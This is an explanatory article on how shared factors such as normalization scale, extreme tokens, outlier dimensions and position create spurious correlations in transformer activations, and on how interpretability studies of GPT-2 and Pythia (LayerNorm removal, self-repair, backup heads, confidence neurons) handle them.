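# Normalization, attention sinks, outliers and position as hidden common causes of neural network activations

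## How one quantity can make many activations move together

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The numbers these layers compute along the way are called activations, and a large language model produces millions of them for a single page of text. That is too many to inspect one at a time, so researchers use summary statistics to find which activations rise and fall together, which vectors point the same way, and which words attend to which others. From these patterns they infer that two neurons respond to related things, or that one part of the network feeds another.

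That inference goes wrong when a third quantity influences both sides of the comparison. Such a quantity is called a common cause: it influences two or more others and so makes them statistically dependent, even if none of them influences another. It may be a number by which a layer divides everything that passes through it, a single word with enormous values, a coordinate that is always large, or a word's position in the text.

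The problem matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what networks can do by the computations inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, warns that attention patterns can often mislead. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to pick out a concept from activations. The review lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

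### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vector has 768 coordinates in the smallest version of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and several thousand in larger models. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The coordinates are numbered the same way for every token, so a researcher can follow coordinate 300 through a whole text.

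Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, and a head computes a score for every pair of tokens: it multiplies the receiving token's vector by one learned matrix and the source token's vector by another, takes the dot product of the two results, and divides by the square root of their length. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the $n$ possible sources into weights:

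$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}}$$

An attention head mixes information from its source tokens in proportion to weights that are positive and sum to 1. The weights share one denominator, so changing one token's score changes all of them. Four sources with equal scores get 0.25 each. If the first score rises by 5, the first weight rises to 0.98 and the other three fall to about 0.007. An attention map, which displays the weights, would show three tokens losing nearly all their attention together, even though their scores did not change. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every other token can draw on.

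Feed-forward layers work on each token separately. They compute a long list of values $h_i = f(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $x$ is the token's vector, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. They then combine these values linearly and add the result to the residual stream. When people refer to a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the $h_i$.

Most current models normalize the residual stream before either kind of layer takes it in. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the older method, LayerNorm, computes

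$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i - \mu)^2.$$

The network learns the gains $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the subtraction of the mean and the shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2}.$$

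Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm, the shorter formula, in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They hypothesized that LayerNorm works because of the division, not the centering. Their models performed about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm and ran 7 to 64 percent faster. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while Meta's Llama language models use RMSNorm (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025), as do Mistral and Qwen (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The two formulas give the same result when the mean is zero, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a mathematically equivalent way to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

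Both methods divide all coordinates of a token's vector by a single number, the normalization scale. For example, with every gain set to 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) unchanged because its root mean square is 1. If the first coordinate rises to 7, the root mean square becomes √13, about 3.6, and the other three outputs shrink from 1 to 0.28 in magnitude, although their inputs stayed the same.

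### Correlation, cosine similarity and principal components

The Pearson correlation of two activations measures how closely they rise and fall together over a set of tokens. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and ranges from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity compares two vectors, such as the activation vectors of two tokens. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

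The Pearson correlation between two activations is the cosine similarity between their lists of values over all tokens, after subtracting each list's mean from its values. This subtraction is the only difference between the two measures, and it causes a good deal of trouble.

### A common cause, worked through

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) traces the modern idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. His book *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, describes a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10 percent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the rest. Each is then ill on 17 percent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 percent, compared with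 2.9 percent if their illnesses were independent. But if we already know whether the food was tainted, knowing that the leading man is ill doesn't help predict whether the leading lady is. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

Activations take a range of values instead of being present or absent, so the simplest model for them is a sum:

$$a_i = b_i z + e_i$$

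Here $a_i$ is activation number $i$, $z$ is the common cause, $b_i$ is the strength with which $z$ drives that activation, and $e_i$ is everything else. Assume that the $e_i$ are uncorrelated with $z$ and with one another, so that no activation has any link to another except through $z$. The covariance of two activations is then $b_i b_j \text{Var}(z)$, and the variance of each is $b_i^2 \text{Var}(z) + \text{Var}(e_i)$. Dividing gives

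$$r_{ij} = \frac{b_i b_j \text{Var}(z)}{\sqrt{\left(b_i^2 \text{Var}(z) + \text{Var}(e_i)\right)\left(b_j^2 \text{Var}(z) + \text{Var}(e_j)\right)}}.$$

If every $b$ is 1, $\text{Var}(z)$ is 4 and every $\text{Var}(e)$ is 1, the correlation between any two activations is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If one of the two has $b = -1$ instead, the correlation is −0.8. With a hundred activations that all have $b = 1$, the first principal component accounts for 80.2 percent of the total variance and each of the others for 0.2 percent. The activations have no connections between them, but someone who saw only these figures could easily conclude that they form one tightly connected group.

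To take $z$ out, a researcher fits a straight line that predicts each activation from $z$ and keeps the residuals, the parts that the line does not predict. In the model the residuals are the $e_i$, and their correlation is 0. Statisticians call the correlation of such residuals the partial correlation given $z$. The three ordinary correlations are enough to compute it:

$$r_{ij \cdot z} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{iz}\, r_{jz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{iz}^2)(1 - r_{jz}^2)}}$$

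In the example, each activation correlates with $z$ at 2/√5, or about 0.894. The product of two such correlations is 0.8, which equals the correlation between the two activations, so the numerator of their partial correlation is zero. Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of $z$, so a value of zero proves independence given $z$ only under extra assumptions, such as jointly normal variables.

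The method also needs $z$ itself, because controlling for a stand-in removes much less of the correlation. Suppose the researcher has never thought of $z$ and controls instead for a third activation, $a_3$, which is $z$ plus noise. The partial correlation of $a_1$ and $a_2$ then falls only from 0.8 to 0.44. Controlling for all 98 others in the group of a hundred lowers it to 0.01, but a partial correlation of that size remains in every one of the 4,950 pairs. An unmeasured common cause typically leaves this kind of trace. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, explain that hidden common causes make the table of partial dependencies dense even when the true network of influences is sparse. Their method splits the table into a sparse part for direct links and a low-rank part (one that a few underlying factors can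 generate) for the dense remainder.

The correlation of 0.8 is real, and anyone who knows $a_1$ can use it to predict $a_2$, just as they can use a falling barometer to predict a storm. A dependency is spurious when someone wrongly takes a real association like this for direct influence or shared content. Sometimes a common cause does mean shared content. If two neurons both respond to French text, their common cause is the language of the text, and a researcher who concludes that they share content is correct. Whether a correlation misleads depends on what $z$ is and on what the researcher has concluded.

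### Four forms

The additive model is the simplest case. The quantities that move activations together in real networks depart from it in different ways, and each departure distorts some measurements but not others.

A shared factor can multiply every activation instead of adding to it, as the normalization scale does in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available research models. If $a_i = s x_i$, where $s$ is the shared factor and the $x_i$ are independent of it and of each other, then the covariance of two activations is $m_i m_j \text{Var}(s)$, where $m_i$ is the mean of $x_i$. If the means are zero, the Pearson correlation is also zero, and only the sizes of the activations rise and fall together. If the means are not zero, the activations correlate even though the $x_i$ are independent. Statisticians knew of this effect in ratios long before neural networks. The textbook *An Introduction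 to the theory of statistics* gives a hypothetical example in which measurements of three human bones are grouped in threes at random. If the first two measurements in each group are divided by the third, the two ratios correlate, and the correlation is about 0.5 if all three measurements vary equally in proportion to their means. Karl Pearson, after whom the correlation coefficient is named, called this "spurious correlation". Regressing out $s$ removes the correlation but leaves the sizes linked. Removing both requires dividing each activation by $s$.

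A few extreme tokens can also make activations look correlated. Suppose two coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, on 999 of a thousand tokens, and both equal 100 on the remaining one. Their correlation is 0.91 over all the tokens and 0 without that one. Pearson knew of this effect too, and the lecture slide *PEARSON'S SHOCK* quotes his conclusion that a mixture of unlike groups will show correlation even if no group shows any by itself. The massive activations at the first token in Llama are extreme values of this kind, and so are the high-norm patches in vision transformers, which use pieces of an image as tokens. Attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention from many heads whatever their meaning, similarly raise the correlation between attention maps. A single extreme token can also make a model's middle layers seem to compress a whole text, and it can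 distort the training of sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. A few dominant inputs can likewise raise similarity scores between networks and layers.

A constant offset behaves differently. If each token has a vector of 1,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the cosine similarity of two tokens will be close to 0. Adding 50 to one coordinate at every token raises the dot product of any two vectors to about 2,500, their squared lengths to about 3,500, and their cosine similarity to about 0.71, whatever the tokens mean. Outlier dimensions raise the cosine similarity between word vectors in this way. The Pearson correlation over tokens between that coordinate and any other does not change, because subtracting the coordinate's mean removes the offset. Strictly, a constant offset is therefore not a common cause, since something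 that never varies cannot make other things vary together. It distorts only measures that don't subtract the mean over tokens. Some studies instead correlate two tokens' vectors across their coordinates. That calculation subtracts each vector's own mean, which the offset raises by only 0.05, so the result is still about 0.71. Pearson correlation therefore protects against offsets only when the means are taken over tokens.

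The last form is a signal that varies with position. If two activations both rise steadily by 6 units from the start of a text to its end, on top of independent noise of variance 1, the rise adds a variance of 3 to each and their correlation is 0.75. Anything outside the network that drifts over the same stretch will also correlate with the activations, which is how position contributes to the match between language models and recordings of human brains. Regressing on position removes a straight-line rise completely but a curved one only in part.

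A map of correlated neurons records the correlation between every pair of neurons in a network or in a sample of it. These correlations can reflect the shared scale, the extreme tokens and the drift with position at the same time.

### When adjusting is a mistake

Regression makes it easy to remove quantities that correlate with the activations, but whether removing a quantity helps depends on its causal role. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) sets out the possible cases for estimating the effect of X on Y. Controlling for Z gives an unbiased estimate if Z is a common cause of both, but if X affects Y through Z, it blocks the effect being estimated. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) formally defines this second mistake as controlling for an intermediate variable, or a proxy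 for one, on the path from cause to outcome.

The normalization scale can be either a common cause or a step on the causal path. It is a common cause of two neurons that read the same normalized vector. It is on the path when an early layer's output enlarges the scale and so shrinks everything that later layers receive. In the toy vector, raising the first coordinate from 1 to 7 cut the second coordinate's output from 1 to 0.28 in size, entirely through the scale. Adjusting for the scale, by holding it at its old value, reduces this effect to zero. That is correct for testing whether the first coordinate's content reaches the second, but wrong for describing the running network. Adjustment also exaggerates the first coordinate's effect on its own output, which rises from 1 to 7 with the scale held but only from 1 to 1.94 in the running network, making the increase more than six times too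 large.

Epidemiologists have seen both outcomes. In about 10 million American births, Schisterman and colleagues found that newborns whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die as those whose mothers did not. Adjusting for birth weight lowered this ratio to 2.03. If smoking kills partly by stunting growth in the womb, which birth weight measures imperfectly, the adjustment removed part of the harm from the estimate. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can also push an estimate away from zero or even flip its sign, although for years it was usually expected to pull estimates toward zero. This happens when the blocked path works against the remaining ones. In the paper's simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer through some paths and lowers it through another, because educated women smoke less. The total effect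 is 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking changes the estimate to 13. The first coordinate in the toy vector is a similar case, because it raises its own output directly and lowers it through the scale.

Researchers cannot tell from a change in the estimate alone which kind of adjustment they have made. Schisterman and colleagues concede that the drop from 2.49 to 2.03 would look the same if it had been appropriate to control for birth weight. Neural network researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can check what the network computes from what. A network computes the scale from the coordinates, so the scale is a common effect of the coordinates as well as a common cause of what comes after. Controlling for a common effect can create associations that were not there before. If a researcher keeps only tokens with one particular scale, a large value in one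 coordinate implies smaller values in the rest, even if the coordinates were independent to begin with. This effect is negligible among thousands of coordinates of similar size, but large when one or two coordinates supply most of the sum of squares.

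## The normalization scale in GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm before every attention and feed-forward layer and once more before the output. Its shared divisor can make unrelated coordinates correlate, as it did with the ratios of bone measurements. Write a normalized coordinate as $x_i = s u_i$, where $u_i$ is the coordinate before the division and $s$ is 1 divided by the normalization scale. Suppose that something elsewhere in the vector drives the scale up and down, such as one attention head with a large and erratic output, so that $s$ is independent of the coordinates under study. Let those coordinates be independent of one another too, and give $s$ and every $u_i$ a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Then

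$$\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = E[s^2]\,E[u_i]\,E[u_j] - 1 = 1.25 - 1 = 0.25,$$

$$\text{Var}(x_i) = E[s^2]\,E[u_i^2] - 1 = 1.25^2 - 1 = 0.5625.$$

The correlation is 0.25/0.5625, or 0.44. It becomes −0.44 if one of the two coordinates has a mean of −1 instead. A researcher can always record the scale and divide the shared factor out. LayerNorm can also remove a shared factor. If whole vectors are longer at some tokens than at others, their coordinates share that factor until the division removes it.

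The more the scale varies, the more correlation it adds. In the example, the standard deviation of its inverse is half the mean, which is a lot. If it were a tenth of the mean, the correlation would be only 0.04. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the standard deviation of the residual stream changes little from one text to another, except at end-of-text markers and at the first token, where it is much larger. The scale therefore probably adds little to the correlations between GPT-2's activations on ordinary tokens. It causes far more trouble when a researcher changes part of the network to see the effect.

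### One component changes and the others follow

A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron. If ten components have outputs of length 1, all at right angles, the sum has length √10, or about 3.16, and each contributes 0.316 after division by that length. (LayerNorm divides by a fixed multiple of the length, which doesn't affect the relative changes described here.) If one output triples, the length of the sum grows to 4.24 and the other nine contributions each shrink by about a quarter, to 0.236. If one output disappears instead, the others' contributions grow by 5 percent. If every pair of outputs has a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one shortens the sum by a larger fraction, so the other contributions grow by 11 percent.

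Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that each component in this way affects almost every later component in the model. These effects are real but carry no particular content. Anyone trying to draw a circuit, the small set of components that together produce some behavior, will find nearly every component connected to nearly every other.

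### Direct logit attribution

To predict the next token, GPT-2 first applies a final LayerNorm to the last residual vector. LayerNorm centers the vector and divides it by its standard deviation. The model then multiplies the result by the output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Without the division, each logit would be a sum with one term per model component, and the terms in the correct token's logit would show how much each attention head contributed to it.

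Direct logit attribution gets such a sum by freezing the scale. Let $r$ be the final residual vector, $c$ the output of one component, $w$ the weights in the output matrix that belong to the correct token, and $\sigma$ the scale in the unmodified run. Researchers can fold LayerNorm's centering, gains and shifts into the neighboring weights, so only the division matters. The method credits the component with

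$$A = \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma}.$$

The true direct effect is the change in the logit when someone subtracts $c$ from the final vector and lets LayerNorm compute a new scale, $\sigma'$:

$$D = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma} - \frac{w \cdot (r - c)}{\sigma'}.$$

Write $L$ for the original logit, $w \cdot r/\sigma$, and $k$ for the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$. A little algebra gives

$$D = A - (k - 1)(L - A).$$

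The correction can matter even though removing one head out of 144 hardly changes the scale, because the change in scale affects the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share of it. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's frozen contribution is 0.3 and the scale falls by 2 percent, so that $k$ is 1.02. The direct effect is then 0.3 − 0.02 × 14.7, or 0.006. Direct logit attribution would make the head look useful, although subtracting its output from the final vector leaves the logit almost unchanged.

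Baroni and colleagues computed $A$ and $D$ for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They defined the error as the average absolute difference between $A$ and $D$, divided by the average size of the true effect. The error was 49 percent in the original model, 0 percent in a copy without LayerNorm, and 58 percent in a control copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

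The error is zero by construction, because the two formulas are the same when a constant replaces $\sigma$. The control is meant to rule out the extra training as the cause of the improvement. It does not show that such training makes attribution worse, since the 95 percent confidence intervals, 30 to 66 percent for the original and 39 to 75 percent for the control, overlap heavily. If the effect of interest is what happens when a head's output is removed, an analyst who ranks GPT-2's heads by direct logit attribution is using scores that are typically off by about half the size of that effect (49 percent).

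### Taking LayerNorm out

In the model without LayerNorm, the researchers took the unusual approach of removing the common cause from the network instead of adjusting for it in the analysis.

Heimersheim did this first, for GPT-2 Small, by replacing the scale, which the network computes separately for each token, with a constant, its average over a few texts. Doing this in all layers at once broke the model irreparably. The cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, is normally about 3, but it stayed far above 20 or stopped being a number. Heimersheim then replaced the scales one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement. The first token and the end-of-text markers got a separate, larger constant, which Heimersheim removed near the end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and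 took two hours on a single graphics processor.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. For GPT-2 Small the schedule ran as follows:

1. Train for 20 steps with LayerNorm in place, at about 524,000 tokens per step.
2. From step 20 to step 42, fix the scale before each feed-forward layer, one layer every two steps, starting with the first.
3. From step 44 to step 66, do the same for the vectors that determine the attention scores.
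4. From step 68 to step 101, do the same for the vectors that supply the information an attention head moves, this time one layer every three steps.
5. Fix the final scale at step 104, then train on to step 300.

They took each constant from the running average at the moment of replacement, because the scale drifts during training. They also added a penalty that pushed the standard deviation of the residual stream toward the same value at every token. An early version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

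The table gives losses on OpenWebText, which was used for the extra training, and on a version of the Pile without sequences that contain tokens not found in OpenWebText. On each dataset, it compares the LayerNorm-free model with the better of the other two models, which was the control on OpenWebText and the original on the Pile.

| GPT-2 model | Parameters | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
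|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 355 million | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| Large | 774 million | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss only slightly. For GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, the gap is 0.067, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 percent. The gap does not grow with model size, at least up to GPT-2 XL. Longer training did not close it, which suggests that LayerNorm gives GPT-2 a slight but lasting advantage.

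On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three samples out of 10,000 were responsible, and the median loss was almost normal. Those three contained tabs, form feeds and similar tokens that the extra training had never covered, and after these the loss on a single token reached as much as 5 million. The likely reason is that LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the output matrix, and therefore the logits, whereas with a constant divisor an unusual input can make the logits arbitrarily large.

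Results from these models may not carry over to the original GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals as similar but recommend caution in using one model as a stand-in for the other.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Researchers had also blamed LayerNorm for errors in attribution patching, an approximation to activation patching. Activation patching runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves back toward the clean one. This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient of the output. This assumes that the output changes linearly between the two prompts.

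There was good reason to suspect that the normalization scale causes errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect. Doubling a residual vector leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero, and the estimate misses any part of a patch in that direction. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity".

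Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts from a standard task, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be continued with "Mary". They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is especially inaccurate, in the original GPT-2 Small, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. The estimates were equally poor in all three. Compared with the control, the LayerNorm-free model's error improved by −0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, which amounts to no improvement. The errors must come mostly from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in the attention layers or the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. The test covers only one small model and one task, but it is a useful warning against attributing every failure to LayerNorm.

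### Self-repair after ablation

When researchers remove an attention head, the correct token's logit often falls by less than the head contributed. If the head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, something has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair, and the obvious explanation is that later components respond to the removal by compensating for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a case of self-repair that later layers cannot explain. In each Pythia block, the attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel on the same vector, so only the final normalization comes after the last block's attention heads. L11H10, head 10 in the last layer of Pythia-160M (counting from zero), therefore has no later attention or feed-forward layer to compensate for its removal, yet removing it still produced self-repair. When Rushing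 and Nanda replaced its output with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even where the head had been pushing it up.

The formula for the direct effect explains how. If an ablation changes the head's frozen contribution by $\Delta A$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta L = (k - 1)\,L + k\,\Delta A.$$

The first term is what the smaller scale adds to the remaining contributions, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution. In the earlier example, the logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.3. With a ratio of 1.02, the first term is about 0.3 and cancels the loss almost exactly. With a ratio of 1.05, it is about 0.75, so removing the head raises the logit by about 0.43 even though the head supported it.

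All this requires ablation to shrink the scale, and it usually does. Rushing and Nanda ablated another head in the same layer, L11H2, over a million tokens, and looked at the 2 percent on which its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output from an unrelated text, the scale fell on 91 percent of these tokens. It fell on 99 percent when they used the head's average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They suggest that a head that strongly favors the correct token tends to point the same way as the other components favoring it, so removing it shortens the sum considerably. They picked both heads because these showed the effect well, so the percentages are not typical.

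Across several models, they found that the final normalization restored around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They present this figure only as a rough indication, and they computed it after limiting every token's value to between 0 and 100 percent, which hides the tokens on which the scale restored more than the full effect or reduced it further. Part of the remaining self-repair comes from a few feed-forward neurons in each case, which normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less of it once the head is gone.

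After an ablation, the contributions of all the surviving components rise together because they share the same LayerNorm divisor. A head viewed on its own can therefore seem to respond to the loss of another. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed, mistakenly, that the models repaired themselves on purpose. They advise freezing LayerNorm during ablations, or at least not substituting zeros, which disturbs the scale most.

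### Correcting the gradients

The same compensation distorts gradients. If ten heads have identical outputs that together make up the whole residual vector, removing any one of them, or even nine, leaves the normalized vector unchanged. Each head's gradient is then exactly zero, and testing the heads one by one will show no effect, although the prediction depends on them completely. Freezing the scale gives each head a tenth of the credit.

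*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this observation. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass that computes the gradients treats the normalization scale as a constant. The method also makes two changes to deal with similar problems elsewhere. It flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, because softmax also has a shared denominator, and tokens carrying the same information can compensate for one another as the ten heads do. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because ordinary gradients count that input twice.

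On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method averaged 2.13 on a score of how well the chosen circuits preserve the model's behavior, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for every task. The two methods did about equally well on the benchmark's second score, which doesn't depend on whether a component helps or hurts.

To see what the frozen scale itself contributed, Edin and colleagues left it out and repeated a test that takes less compute. They ranked the words of an input by importance and measured how much deleting the top ones worsened the model's prediction. On yes-or-no questions, removing the freeze lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.36 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.59 to 0.37 for a Gemma model with 2 billion. Most other combinations of model and dataset also got worse. The exception was Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which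 did better without the freeze on five of the six datasets and equally well on the sixth. Freezing the scale is therefore a good default, though it doesn't help every model.

This is compatible with the finding that attribution patching gained nothing when LayerNorm was removed, because the two studies used the gradient for different tasks. Baroni and colleagues used it to predict the effect of patching one activation in the running network, and compensation through the scale is part of that effect. Edin and colleagues wanted a ranking of components or words that holds up when many are removed at once and the remaining ones can no longer compensate for them.

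### Telling real backups from rescaled ones

Some heads do take over when others are removed. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads contribute much to the prediction of "Mary" in the example about the store. The logit for "Mary" is initially 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing all three heads reduces this difference by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that become active when the three are missing.

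Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tried to find such backups without knowing in advance which heads they were. They ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already ablated, and ranked the heads by how much larger their effect was in the second case. They scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ranking scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

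Rescaling might have explained the Pythia results, because removing three heads with large outputs changes the scale in every later LayerNorm, and that alone could increase the effect of any remaining head. Gong and colleagues therefore recorded the scales of the intact model and used them in all the ablated runs. If rescaling had produced the ranking, the score would have dropped, but it rose to 0.983. Fixing the means that LayerNorm subtracts as well gave 0.978. The backups kept 81 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads went from about zero to clearly negative. Rescaling had been increasing the effects of the heads that were not backups, so removing it made the backups easier to distinguish.

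This test covers only eight backups, all from one much-studied circuit, and only four of them ranked in the top eight without the freeze. Still, few experiments separate the two explanations as clearly. About a fifth of the apparent backup behavior went through the scale.

Gong and colleagues also tried a method that uses only correlation. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact model. This scored 0.93, nearly as good as the ablations. But all eight backups are in the last three of the model's twelve layers, and heads in late layers tend to score high on this measure whether or not they are backups. Among the heads in those three layers, the correlation method scored only 0.776, while the ablation method scored 0.909. Gong and colleagues also knocked out each method's top eight heads along with the name movers. The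 correlation method's eight reproduced the effect of knocking out the true backups less well than the ablation method's eight did, and on the lead of "Mary" over "John" they came no closer than a random set of heads.

### Confidence neurons

In all these cases the scale got in the way. GPT-2 also contains neurons that work through it.

A few neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer have very large output weights, yet their outputs hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalizes large weights, so these should have shrunk unless they did something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains what they do. The model's output matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and it multiplies about a dozen of those dimensions by almost zero. The neurons write almost exclusively along these dimensions. This lengthens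 the residual vector without favoring any token, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If such a neuron doubles the scale, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probabilities are more evenly spread. Entropy, the usual measure of this spread, rises, which is why these neurons are also called entropy neurons.

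Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by freezing the scale. They set each neuron to its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss, first with LayerNorm working normally and then with the scale held at its recorded value. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect of six confidence neurons much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. They also found neurons of this kind in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The division works the same way in Llama's RMSNorm.

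One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Its influence is greatest on repeated text, where models become very sure of what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron responds to attention heads that detect repetition, and disabling one of these heads in layer 5 substantially reduced its activation. Repetition therefore changes the normalization scale through this neuron, which makes the model's predictions more cautious.

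If this account is right, the neurons should have no effect once LayerNorm is removed. Baroni and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons stood out by their weights before and after the removal. Fixing all three at their average activations lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent in the original model, but changed neither in the model without LayerNorm.

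The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the typical gap between the confidence and accuracy of its predictions grew from 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled neurons cannot fully explain this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free version, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained. In GPT-2 XL, extra training with LayerNorm in place lowered the entropy more than the training that removed LayerNorm.

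### When to freeze the scale

Direct logit attribution barely detects a confidence neuron, because the method holds the scale fixed and the neuron acts almost entirely by changing it. For L11H10 in Pythia, holding the scale fixed is more informative, because the rise in the other logits after the head is removed doesn't reflect what the head computes. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the distinction rests on other evidence. The confidence neurons have large weights despite the training penalty on weight size, which makes sense only if the scale changes, and they raise the scale on ordinary text where a less confident prediction is better. Rushing and Nanda regard the self-repair through LayerNorm as a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual vector, and found no sign that it served a purpose.

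Heimersheim took the ease of removing LayerNorm as evidence that the common practice of freezing the scale probably hides nothing important. This is reasonable for most components, and the 100 random neurons support it, but it may not hold for every component because a model can lose a mechanism and still predict text nearly as well. In this argument, Heimersheim also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of freezing. Freezing the scale at the value recorded for each token doesn't change an unmodified run, apart from rounding error, while replacing it with a single average, as the removal does, breaks GPT-2 unless the model is trained further.

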